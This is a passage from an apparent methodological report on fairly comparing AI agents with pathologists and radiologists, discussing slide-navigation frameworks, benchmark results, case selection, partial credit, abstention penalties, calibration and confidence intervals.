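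Liao and colleagues conclude that acquiring evidence is the main bottleneck, but the fall to 2.0% exaggerates the problem. The search could keep at most six areas at low magnification, three within each of those, and two within each of the three, for a total of 36 at high magnification. No model could have kept most of a large tumour under that limit, and a pathologist does not need to see all of a tumour to identify it. The models also misread many of the regions that the pathologists had found for them. Finding the evidence was probably their weakest skill, but they would still have made many mistakes if they had found it.

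### The same model with and without a way to navigate

GIANT, the framework from *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, lets a general-purpose model move around a slide without operating a website. The model first receives the question and an overview about 1,000 pixels across, with guide lines marking the coordinates. It writes its reasoning and requests a rectangle by giving its position, width and height. The software cuts that rectangle from the slide, scales it to about 1,000 pixels on its longer side and adds it to the conversation, where the earlier images stay available. The model can therefore jump from the overview to any cell in one step. It has to answer after at most 19 crops.

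Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-5 using GIANT with GPT-5 in four other set-ups. In the first, GPT-5 received only the text of the question. In the second, it also received the overview. In the third, it answered separately for each of 30 small random patches, and the majority answer counted. In the fourth, it worked through the GIANT loop, but the software returned random regions instead of the ones it requested. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged across categories in the first three rows.

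| Task | Question only | Overview | Random patches, majority vote | Loop, random regions | Loop, chosen regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type (30 options) | 2.3 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Organ (20 options) | 6.2 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Prostate cancer grade (6 options) | 5.3 | 12.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 23.4 |
| Questions generated from reports | 54.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 58.0 |
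| Questions written by pathologists | 45.3 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 57.0 |

The same model scored 9.2% on cancer type with the overview and 32.3% with GIANT, so the software clearly made a difference. The loop with random regions scored 26.5%, which means about three-quarters of the 23-point gain came from seeing a series of closer views and reasoning about them together. Choosing the regions added about six points. On the pathologists' questions it added 2.3 points, or three questions out of 128, which could easily be chance. These figures suggest that deliberate choice of regions played a smaller role than the researchers conclude when they say it drives the gains.

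A pathologist compared the regions GIANT chose with random ones for 50 slides, without knowing which were which. The pathologist judged GIANT's regions more useful for 24 slides, the random ones more useful for seven, and the two equally useful for 19. Many of the tumours may have been large enough to show up in a random region.

GPT-5 also misread what it had found. A board-certified pathologist reviewed 28 of its reasoning traces on a harder, open-ended version of the cancer task. The model would settle on a diagnosis early and reinterpret conflicting findings to fit it. It also described skin structures, such as hair follicles and glands, that were not there. TITAN, a specialised pathology model that cannot hold a conversation, scored 88.8% on the cancer types, so the slides contained far more information than GPT-5 used.

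*PathReasoning* (Zhang, Xu and Wang, 2025) tested a comparable system in which GPT-4o proposes a region, examines it, and then judges whether it has enough evidence to stop or should try elsewhere, for up to ten rounds. In the baseline, GPT-4o chose one region from the overview and answered from that. The loop did better in 10 of 13 cancer groups, with an average improvement in accuracy of 17.9%. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds and began to level off after about ten.

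The researchers also passed the chosen regions to three pathology models, which did not depend on GPT-4o's reading of them. A simple classifier built on those models' output distinguished the cancer subtypes better with the loop's regions than with those from the single choice. The improvement was 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The loop therefore found somewhat better tissue, but because the single choice allowed only one look, the experiment can't separate the effect of better judgement about where to look from the effect of looking more often.

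### Trouble with the software and trouble with seeing

An agent using a slide viewer has to operate an unfamiliar program as well as read tissue. Two 2026 benchmarks of general-purpose agents help separate these skills, although neither involves diagnosis.

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five web applications for professional work: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks require following events over time, understanding graphics and reasoning in three dimensions. The best agent completed 19.1% of them, while people without expertise in the field completed more than 80%.

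The people were not experts, so a lack of professional knowledge probably does not explain this gap of at least 60 points. An agent could therefore do badly on a slide viewer for reasons unrelated to pathology, such as misreading the display or using the program badly. Either mistake can make an agent fail a task, so the success rate doesn't show which one occurred.

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the difficulty of operating an application. Agents worked on 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining objects, tracking motion and tracing cells, using a simple tool that displayed any part of the image on request. Each agent then wrote a program to draw its answer, and the researchers ran the program without giving it access to the image. The program therefore couldn't analyse the pixels, and any information from the image had to come through the model's vision.

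Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2. The next model scored 37.8 and the weakest 12.1. The agents were compared with other programs, not people. Conventional image-processing programs averaged 16.6 on the 34 tasks where they applied. Networks trained for a single task sometimes scored far higher than the agents. On images of the retina, one such network scored 97.5 and the best agent scored 18.8.

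On the same tasks, all ten models scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher at recognising what was in an image than at drawing exactly where it was. On a tissue image, for example, the three leading models each traced all 11 glands, but their scores ranged from 39.7 to 65.0. A diagnosis may not require an exact outline, but judging a tumour's border or invasion depends on where one tissue ends and another begins. The models also scored lower on real images than on computer-generated ones (40.8 versus 73.8 for Gemini), although the two groups contained different tasks.

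In one example, a circuit board had two defects, one of them a thin trace. Gemini requested 70 views and marked both defects, while Claude requested seven and missed the trace.

Low scores on *MarrBench* do not always reflect poor vision. Tang and colleagues point out that the drop in performance between recognising an object and drawing it could come from problems with perception, memory or programming. Each model attempted each task only once, and 49 of the tasks had a single test input.

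A cleaner way to measure how operating software affects a model's score is to keep the model and tasks the same and change only the software. Subtracting a *MarrBench* score from a *GauntletBench* score doesn't isolate that effect, because the tasks and scales differ. On *GameDevBench*, a benchmark of video game development, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0% when the software showed it images or video of its work. *GUITAR-Bench* runs Claude Opus 5.5 in two versions of the agent software for the same reason. One is a commercial coding agent with its own planning and memory, and the other supplies only the three latest screenshots, some notes and a list of the pages visited.

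### Four conditions that would locate the failure

The same approach could show where an agent fails on a slide. It would require testing the same model on the same cases under three conditions, and having a specialist work from what the agent saw.

| Condition | What the reader receives | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free navigation | The agent receives the whole slide in the viewer | Any of the four failures |
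| Expert-chosen regions | The agent receives the slide with the diagnostic areas and magnifications marked | Operating the viewer, perceiving, interpreting, reporting |
| Ready-made crops | The agent receives images of those areas and no viewer | Perceiving, interpreting, reporting |
| Agent's screens only | A specialist receives the screens that the agent opened, in order | The specialist cannot recover evidence that the agent never displayed |

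Suppose an agent gets 10 of 35 cases right with free navigation, 12 with marked regions and 22 with ready-made crops. Marking the regions adds only two correct cases, so deciding where to look is not the main obstacle. Replacing the viewer with crops adds ten more, which suggests that the agent has trouble reaching the marked regions or keeping track of its screenshots. Poor navigation cannot explain the 13 cases it still misses. Replacing the crops with a written description would help to separate errors of perception from errors of interpretation. A pathologist could also read the agent's notes to find answers that it worked out correctly but reported badly.

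Fixing one failure can reveal another, so these differences don't each account for a fixed share of the accuracy gap. For example, an agent that never reaches the tumour can't misread it, but may misread it once it gets there. *GraFT* (2026) gives an example from a test of spatial reasoning about video. Replacing a small model's perception of the scene with correct data raised its average score from 50.0 to 76.6. The remaining errors were largest on tasks that also required several steps of reasoning or information about the order of events.

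Expert-chosen crops also give the agent a hint about what matters, but researchers can weaken the hint by adding an equal number of crops from uninformative parts of the slide. A specialist should also read the crops to confirm that they contain enough information for a diagnosis. In *DALPHIN*, pathologists had selected the images in advance and GPT-5 still trailed the experts at naming the lesion, which suggests that finding the right region is not the only difficulty.

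Showing a pathologist the agent's own screens is the most direct check on whether the agent had the evidence it needed. If the pathologist can name 28 of the 35 diseases from those screens, the agent usually had the evidence and failed at a later step. If the pathologist can name only eight, the agent usually lacked the evidence.

*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test. Its system, AdaptivePath, has a navigation network trained on tissue images labelled as normal or abnormal. Pathologists who did not know how the images had been selected were right 82.9% of the time with AdaptivePath's selections, 89.7% with a pathologist's, 50.9% with those of an earlier system called PathAgent, and 34.3% with random ones. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PathAgent*, had assembled the earlier system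 from existing models without training them for navigation.

The choice of images made a difference of up to 55 points for these pathologists, while choosing regions instead of receiving random ones made a difference of six points or less for GPT-5 with GIANT. The numbers are not directly comparable because the slides and questions were different, but a likely reason for the gap is that a reader who misinterprets good images gains little from having them. Judging navigation only by the agent's final answers may therefore underestimate how much navigation matters.

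For the pilot, the test would need only the screens from each session and a pathologist who had not seen the slides. Another pathologist should also choose a control set of the same number of screens for each case, because even a specialist might do worse with still images than with a slide they can move around.

### How much tuning is fair

The agents in the pilot received hints on using the viewer, but the pathologist presumably did not. This raises the question of how much researchers can adjust an agent before the comparison favours it.

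It is fair to give the agent instructions for the viewer. The specialist has had years of practice with slides and viewers, and an agent that fails because it can't find the zoom button reveals little about its ability in pathology. A specialist who is new to the viewer should likewise get a few practice slides.

Help that contains expertise in the subject is different. One test is whether the same change would help with any very large image, such as a map or a circuit board. A tool that jumps to given coordinates or a record of the areas already opened would help, but a network trained on pathologists' labels would not. AdaptivePath identified cancer subtypes with 80.1% accuracy across six groups of cancers, compared with 47.9% for GIANT. The systems also differ in how they describe and weigh the images, so navigation may not account for the whole gap. Either way, an agent with a component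 that contains subject expertise is partly a specialised system, so its score can't be used to answer the pilot's question about general-purpose products.

Specialised tools do not always help, either. Buckley and colleagues let GPT-5 consult CONCH, a pathology model that rates how well an image matches a description. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.7% on organs but fell from 32.3% to 18.6% on cancer types. The researchers suspect from the reasoning traces that GPT-5 sometimes proposed a wrong diagnosis and used CONCH to confirm it.

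Researchers should make any adjustments on slides that are not in the test. Suppose they try ten versions of a prompt on the 35 test cases, each with a true accuracy of 30%. An average version would get 10 or 11 cases right, but the best would get about 15 if their results varied independently. Reporting that version's score would make the agent look about 12 percentage points better than it is. Buckley and colleagues wrote their prompts using ten separate images. They chose the number of steps by trying values from 1 to 25 and keeping the most accurate one across all tasks, which may have favoured GIANT slightly if they used the test questions.

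A single run is a poor basis for choosing between versions. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their scientific agents five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task on some runs but not on others, and they estimate that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. They also found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it.

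Limits on how long an agent or specialist can look at an image need as much attention as prompts. GIANT stops after 20 steps, but a pathologist can keep searching when a case is difficult. *PathReasoning* reports that pathologists take 4 to 15 minutes on average to analyse a slide. Researchers should either let the agent continue until extra steps stop helping or give the specialist a limit as well.

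How much to tune the agent also depends on who will use the result. A student who opens a chatbot in a browser will not write navigation hints or install a better viewer, so the untuned score is the relevant one. A laboratory that wants to know what the model could do with proper support needs the tuned score. Reporting both scores for the same model and cases also shows how much of the accuracy gap better software can close.

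## How cases are chosen and answers scored

An agent's score also depends on which cases the researchers choose and how they mark the answers. One example is Radiology's Last Exam, a series of tests that Datta and colleagues run at the CRASH Lab of Ashoka University in India. The lab first tested a newer model on the same cases under the same rules, and later changed both at once.

### Fifty hard cases

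The first version, from September 2025, has 50 "spot diagnosis" cases, in which the reader names the disease from an image, without patient history or earlier scans. The researchers chose difficult cases, including CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%, while GPT-5, the best of five models, scored 30%.

The researchers told each model that it was a board-certified diagnostic radiologist and asked for the single most specific final diagnosis, on one line. They included a few sample answers to show the format. Because they used the companies' ordinary web interfaces, as a patient or doctor would, they could not fix settings such as temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's word choices) or rule out updates to a model between runs.

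Experts marked the answers blind and gave partial credit for near misses. A near miss could apparently earn half a mark, since there are totals such as 29.5 out of 50. Percentages are therefore shares of the available marks, which can differ from the share of cases diagnosed correctly. For example, a reader could score 25.5 by naming 25 diseases exactly and coming close on one, or by naming ten exactly and coming close on 31.

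The researchers ran each model three times and used kappa to measure how far the runs agreed beyond chance. Average kappa was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.61 for o3, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.41 for Grok-4. Even the most consistent model earned different marks on some cases from one run to the next, so someone who consults a chatbot once sees only one of the answers it might give.

In the separate test at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 25% to 26%, about two marks below its score in the main test. The change of set-up may therefore have mattered more than the extra reasoning, though the two-mark difference could also be chance.

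### Mistakes that the test itself can encourage

Besides failures to see a finding, the researchers identified errors of interpretation and of communication. GPT-5 made an error of interpretation in a case of Joubert syndrome, a developmental disorder of the brain. It detected a change in one part of the brainstem but named a different disease that affects that part, without considering alternatives. An error of communication occurs when the conclusion contradicts the findings. For example, GPT-5 described signs of over-inflated lungs on one chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

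The researchers also described four biases that may have contributed to such errors:

- Confirmation bias: GPT-5 briefly noted signs of a malformed thigh bone but went back to its first idea, a hip disorder.
- Availability bias: it tended to diagnose rare abnormalities in the chest as common acute conditions, such as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.
- Inattentional bias: it concentrated on a false dark patch in the spleen and neglected a diseased liver in the same image.
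- Framing: it found two abnormal connections between the bones of a foot but reported only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

The error in the foot example may be due as much to the prompt as to the model. A model that favors common diseases also loses more marks on a test full of rare ones than it would on cases from an emergency department, where pneumonia is often the right answer.

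### What could lie behind a score of 1%

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%, or half a mark out of 50. The model may have read the scans very poorly, but a score this low can also occur if the images fail to load, the model refuses to interpret them, its answers are too general to earn marks, or someone records the results wrongly.

The researchers published the models' reasoning on two cases. Claude described the image in both, which makes a general failure to load images or a blanket refusal less likely. One image showed a Spigelian hernia, a hernia through the side of the abdominal wall. Claude answered "small bowel obstruction" and added that it could not tell from one image whether the cause was scar tissue, a hernia, a tumour or something else. The other showed a Dandy-Walker malformation, a defect in the back part of the brain. Claude gave that diagnosis, and the researchers had marked the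 same answer from o3 as correct.

Full marks for that answer would add 2% to a run's score, so the 1% may be an average over several runs, or the published answer may not come from the run that counted.

The researchers also rated Claude's reproducibility as poor, because its kappa was between −0.02 and 0.00. But kappa can be close to zero for a reader who consistently gets almost every case wrong. If Claude got one case right in the first run, a different one in the second and none in the third, the first two runs would agree on 48 of the 50 cases, or 96%. Chance would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa would be (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or −0.02. Comparing either run with the third would give 0. These match the values the researchers reported, so Claude may have consistently failed almost every case.

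Errors in testing software can also produce misleading scores. SAIL Lab (2026), which publishes a leaderboard for models that answer questions about medical images, lists several in the notes to its results. Earlier scripts had recorded "yes" as the correct answer to every question. One version of the results labeled GPT-5 mini's answers as GPT-5.6 Sol's. On one set of images, the lab could read only 90.2% of Kimi K3's answers, because the model's reasoning exceeded the limit on output length. SAIL Lab excludes unreadable answers from the score, but counting them as wrong would lower it.

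Nothing suggests that an error of this kind affected Claude's result. Someone would have to check all 50 answers to find out what did.

### Whether Gemini passed the trainees

In November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro earned 25.5 marks, or 51%, on the same cases in a single run on Google's AI Studio website. Datta and colleagues also tested it with a longer-reasoning setting through the programming interface, which lets software send requests directly to the model. It earned 29.5, 26 and 30 marks in three runs, an average of 57%. They announced that it was the first generalist model to outperform radiology trainees on the test.

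One case of acute appendicitis shows how the models' reasoning had changed. GPT-5 had wavered between Crohn's disease and a bowel that had folded into itself. Gemini located the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, and noted signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat. It ruled out five other conditions and gave the correct diagnosis.

The claim that Gemini beat the trainees is less secure than the improvement over GPT-5. Gemini led them by three marks in the web test, but its three runs through the programming interface differed by up to four. The trainees' overall score is also in doubt. It is reported as 45%, but their reported scores for each type of scan, weighted by the number of cases, average about 56%. At 56% they would have earned 28 marks, 2.5 more than Gemini earned in the web test and half a mark fewer than it earned through the programming interface.

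A second number in the first version's results, a Friedman statistic of 336, is impossible as described. The Friedman test checks whether several groups perform differently on the same cases. It ranks the groups on each case, and the statistic is largest when the ranking is the same every time. Its maximum is the number of cases multiplied by one less than the number of groups. With 50 cases and seven groups (radiologists, trainees and five models), the maximum is 50 × 6 = 300. The researchers may have ranked the eight human readers and five models individually, which would raise the maximum to 600.

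They also report a p-value of 1.00 for every comparison between GPT-5's three effort levels and the human readers. That would mean no evidence of a difference, which is hard to believe when GPT-5 scored 26% and the radiologists 83%. The value is probably for comparisons of the effort levels with one another.

These problems do not explain the 53-point gap between GPT-5 and the radiologists. They matter more for the claim about the trainees, because one uncertain figure can reverse it.

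### How the choice of cases changes the gap

Spectrum bias distorts a score when test cases are harder, easier or more typical than those seen in practice. The CRASH Lab researchers acknowledge that their test has this bias. In the example below, a specialist gets 98% of routine cases and 83% of hard ones right, while an agent gets 93% and 30%. The hard-case scores come from the radiologists and GPT-5, but the routine-case scores are invented.

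| Share of hard cases in the test | Specialist | Agent | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.0% | 30.0% | 53.0 points |
| 50% | 90.5% | 61.5% | 29.0 points |
| 10% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 9.8 points |

Neither reader's ability changes from row to row. The 53-point gap is accurate for hard cases but would badly overstate how often the readers differ in a clinic where one case in ten is hard.

The gap between AI and specialists can also be wider in routine work, where many scans are normal. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI comes up short in radiology qualifying exams* reports on an AI system that interpreted 300 X-rays. The system detected 83.6% of the abnormalities, compared with 84.1% for the radiologists, but it correctly cleared only 75.2% of the normal images, compared with 87.3%. On a test made up entirely of abnormal X-rays, the gap would have been half a point. If nine in ten X-rays were normal,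 accuracy would be 76.0% for the system and 87.0% for the radiologists, a gap of 11 points. A test in which the answer to every case is a disease can't measure how well a system clears normal scans.

If researchers pick hard cases by choosing ones that specialists misread, the specialists will score low on them however good they are. In the same study, the AI system correctly read 134 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly, and 10 of the 20 that most radiologists had misread. The radiologists scored below 50% on those 20 by definition, so the system did at least as well as they did.

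Selecting cases that models fail has the opposite effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. One criterion was "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure would be surprising. The benchmark is good for finding weaknesses, and 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception. But its questions favour people by design, just as a set of X-rays that radiologists had misread would favour models.

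People and models often find different questions difficult, so it is hard to choose cases that are equally difficult for both. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, examined this with Spain's 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. For each of 828 questions, they compared the proportion of human candidates who answered correctly with the proportion of 12 model configurations that did. The configurations were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts.

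The correlation between how difficult people and models found the questions was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both ranked them in the same order of difficulty. It was 0.63 in a simulation where the models were better than people by the same amount on every question. Most of these questions did not depend on images, so the correlation may be different for scans and slides. The models' odds of answering correctly on questions with images were about a third of their odds on the others.

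Readers may also change their answers because they know they are taking a test. In the Spigelian hernia case, o3 also identified a mass in the kidney. It listed a simple cyst as a possibility but wrote that cancer was "more likely on a diagnostic quiz". A radiologist who knows that a colleague chose difficult cases may reason the same way. In a clinic, a reader who expected every mass to be unusual would raise many false alarms.

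Textbook cases, such as those in the veterinary pilot, have clear and typical features, which should help both agents and specialists, but not necessarily equally. An agent that learned about diseases mainly from written descriptions may do well when a case matches the description and badly when it does not, whereas a specialist has seen many untidy examples. If so, textbook cases would make the gap between them look smaller than it is in routine work.

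### The argument for hard cases

The CRASH Lab researchers chose hard cases because expert judgement matters most in them and mistakes have the most serious consequences. They also want regulators to require tests on complex cases, since an AI system can do well on common diseases and still fail on dangerous rare ones. This is a good reason to test on hard cases, and reporting those results separately keeps good scores on the many easy cases from hiding the failures.

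Difficult cases may also distinguish between two readers better than the same number of routine ones, which helps when specialists' time is expensive. A case that every reader gets right doesn't show which reader is better. In the Spanish study, all 12 model configurations answered the same 668 of 828 questions correctly, so only the other 160 could distinguish between them.

To estimate performance in practice, researchers usually take every case that arrives during a set period, or a random sample of them. They can then add a separate set of hard cases and report the two results side by side. To avoid favouring the AI agents or the specialists, people who are not taking the test should decide which cases are hard before seeing any model's answers.

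Professional examinations account for difficulty by adjusting the pass mark. In the Angoff method, judges estimate how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates. If they estimate 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three questions, the pass mark is 1.8 out of 3, and harder questions would lower it.

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) used Angoff pass marks in a simulation of the fellowship examination of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists. Of the systems they tested, only their company's specialised radiology model passed. The result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the model's developer and the examination was simulated. An Angoff pass mark also reflects what people find hard, so it has the same limitation as a test set chosen by radiologists.

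### Exact answers and near misses

The simplest scoring rule gives one mark for the exact diagnosis and none for any other answer. None of the five models' published answers for the Spigelian hernia would earn a mark. Claude's "small bowel obstruction" would score the same as Grok 4's "abdominal aortic aneurysm", even though Claude listed a hernia as a possible cause and Grok named a disease of a different organ system.

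Partial credit can separate these answers, but someone has to decide which are close enough to earn it. The CRASH Lab researchers set their rules in advance and settled doubtful cases by consensus, but they concede that some of the marking was subjective. They suggest using a standard ontology, a structured list of diseases that shows how they are related. A grader could then give half a mark for, say, naming the right family of tumour but the wrong type.

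Partial credit can change the gap between agents and specialists considerably. Suppose a specialist names 80 out of 100 diseases exactly and comes close on six, while an agent names 30 exactly and comes close on 40. The gap is 50 points under exact matching and 33 points when near misses earn half a mark (83 against 50). Exact matching is more useful if every near miss would lead to the wrong treatment, but partial credit may be more useful if a doctor will use the answer only to decide which tests to order. Publishing the numbers of exact, near and wrong answers lets readers apply whichever rule suits them.

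A stricter rule gives credit only when the reasoning is sound as well. Young, Paloka and colleagues applied both rules to 106 questions from an American examination for trainee radiologists in *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*. Under the stricter rule, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 71.7% to 60.4%, and Grok 2.0's fell from 52.8% to 34.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 34.9% to 30.2%, which left it 3.8 points behind Grok. The stricter rule removes some lucky guesses, but a fair comparison would require specialists to explain their answers too.

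Researchers can also require a reader to be right repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four right. Some drop is inevitable, because a reader who is right 97% of the time would get four in a row only 88.5% of the time if the attempts were independent. An agent that is usually right but unpredictable would score much lower under this rule, and so might a specialist, though researchers rarely test specialists more than once.

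### Giving marks for "I don't know"

Under all of these rules, an answer can earn marks but never lose any, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining, or declining to answer a case. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that four widely used language-model benchmarks work this way. On a question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The agents in the veterinary pilot never abstained, and the pilot's scoring would not have rewarded them for doing so.

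A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. For example, two readers might each see the same number of cases, 100. One answers them all and gets 55 right and 45 wrong, while the other gets 45 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Marks lost for each wrong answer | Reader who always answers | Reader who abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 |
| ⅓ | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
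| 3 | −80 | 0 |

The reader who always answers scores 10 marks more than the reader who abstains when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but 20 marks fewer when each wrong answer loses one mark. Their scores are equal when the penalty is a third of a mark.

The penalty also determines how sure a reader should be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses *L* marks, and the reader has probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) marks on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). The reader should therefore be more than 50% sure if the penalty is one mark, and more than 75% sure if it is three. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer, so it should probably be higher when testing a chatbot that patients will use alone than when testing one whose answers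 radiologists will check.

The agent and the specialist both need to be told the scoring rule before they start. If the agent is told that mistakes lose marks but the specialist thinks every case needs an answer, their scores will partly reflect different strategies. Researchers should also distinguish, as Ravikumar does, between abstention due to uncertainty and refusal due to a safety policy, which belongs in a different evaluation. A chatbot that declines to interpret any medical scan has not shown that it can recognise which scans are beyond its ability.

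### The second version of Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab let models abstain in version 2.0 of its test, released in July 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder, each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong. "I don't know" scored zero. The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case.

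Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model scored 758. The radiologists' total is about half of the 2,000-point maximum, but their accuracy can't be calculated from it without separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 149 right and 51 wrong would score (149 − 51) × 10 = 980 points with 74.5% accuracy. A reader who got 98 right with full confidence and abstained on the other 102 would also score 980.

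The lab used three measures, and a different model led on each.

| Measure | What it rewards | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score | Correct answers given with confidence, and caution when wrong | Claude Fable 5 |
| Accuracy | Correct diagnoses across all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, many cases answered, and doubtful ones passed to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

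Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy, but no model came close on the confidence-weighted score, where the best was 231 points behind them.

Abstaining lowers a model's raw accuracy, so the accuracy ranking favours models that attempt every case. This may help explain why Gemini 3 Pro came first despite being older than several of its rivals. The research team also observed that several models would have scored much higher on the confidence-weighted measure if they had guessed less. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong, in many cases with high confidence.

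The handover measure is closest to how a hospital might use such a system, but it combines three quantities in one number. A hospital short of radiologists might care most about how many cases the model can handle alone, while one worried mainly about missed cancers would put more weight on reliability, so the two could reasonably prefer different models.

The confidence-weighted score has a weakness if its intermediate levels, like the highest one, add as many points for a correct answer as they subtract for a wrong one. A reader who is 60% sure would then score highest on average by claiming full confidence, because each step up in confidence raises the expected score. A reader who is 40% sure would do best to abstain. Readers would have an incentive to judge whether they are more than 50% sure, but not to report how sure they are.

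The Brier score, which Ravikumar recommends reporting with accuracy, avoids this. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better. Readers get the best average score by stating their actual chance of being right. For example, a reader who is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the same reader always claimed certainty, the average would be 0.40, because the 40% of answers that are wrong would each score 1 and the rest would score 0.

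Ravikumar also recommends expected calibration error, which groups cases by stated confidence and compares that confidence with actual accuracy. If an agent says it is 90% sure on 50 cases and gets 30 of them right, its confidence is 30 points too high. The measure averages the size of these differences over all groups, giving more weight to larger groups. It can't replace accuracy, because a reader who always states 50% confidence and is right half the time has no calibration error.

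The scores of the two versions can't be compared directly because both the cases and the scoring changed. The difference between GPT-5's 30% in version 1 and Claude Fable 5's 38% (758 out of 2,000) in version 2.0 may therefore not reflect improvement. Gemini's score on the original 50 cases is better evidence of progress. The lab plans to add new models to version 2.0 over time, which will allow the same kind of comparison on a larger set.

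### Test cases that a model may have seen before

A model can also score well because the test was in its training data. If a radiology image was published with its diagnosis, or an exam question was copied to several websites, the model may recall the answer without interpreting the image. Specialists can remember cases too, but a model may have processed far more published material than any one person could read.

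Young and colleagues looked for signs of leaked material by rewriting 63 of the American examination questions that came with images. Accuracy was 56.1% on the original questions and 49.2% on the rewritten ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and they suggest that leaked material may have played only a limited role.

The experiment would detect memorised wording better than memorised images, because every question kept its original image. A model that had learned to associate a particular scan with a diagnosis could still use that knowledge. The seven-point fall in accuracy is large enough to matter if it is real, but it need not reflect memorisation, because the new questions may have been harder. Giving both versions to trainees who had seen neither would help to settle this. If their accuracy also fell by seven points, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

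The CRASH Lab tries to prevent leaks by keeping its cases private. Other groups can run their models on the first version's cases by arrangement, but the lab keeps the answers and does the scoring. The protection is incomplete because the researchers had to upload the images to the AI companies' websites. They switched off data retention where they could, but accept that some data may have remained. They also published two of the 50 cases with their diagnoses. It would be sensible to leave those two out of later rounds, since together they can account for up to four percentage points of a score.

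The lab has not released the cases or the complete results, which makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't recalculate the trainees' score or read the answers that earned Claude 1%. The lab could publish each reader's mark on each case, with the cases identified only by number, without revealing any images or diagnoses. That would be enough to correct the trainees' average and the Friedman statistic. To explain Claude's score, someone would have to read its answers beside the images, which an independent radiologist could do under a confidentiality agreement.

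## What a test of 35 or 50 cases can establish

The veterinary pilot would have produced somewhat different scores on another 35 slides of the same kind, even with the same agents, pathologist and scoring rule. A confidence interval estimates how large such chance differences could be. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Here, the true value is the share of a very large number of similar cases that an agent or pathologist would get right.

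### How uncertain each score is

The standard interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share of correct answers, *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. For ChatGPT's 2 of 35 in condition A, this gives −2.0% to 13.4%, although accuracy can't be negative. For a score of 0 of 35, the interval has no width, which would imply certainty that the agent could never succeed.

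The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It asks which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising, and calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. Its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ChatGPT's 10 of 35 in condition B, *p* is 0.2857 and *z*²/*n* is 0.1098. The centre of the interval is (0.2857 + 0.0549) / 1.1098 = 0.307. The distance to each limit is 1.96 × √(0.00583 + 0.00078) / 1.1098 = 0.144. The interval therefore runs from 16.3% to 45.1%.

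| Reader and condition | Correct out of 35 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surfer, A | 1 | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| ChatGPT, A | 2 | 1.6% to 18.6% |
| Surfer, B | 3 | 3.0% to 22.4% |
| ChatGPT, B | 10 | 16.3% to 45.1% |
| ChatGPT and Surfer, C | 24 each | 52.0% to 81.4% |
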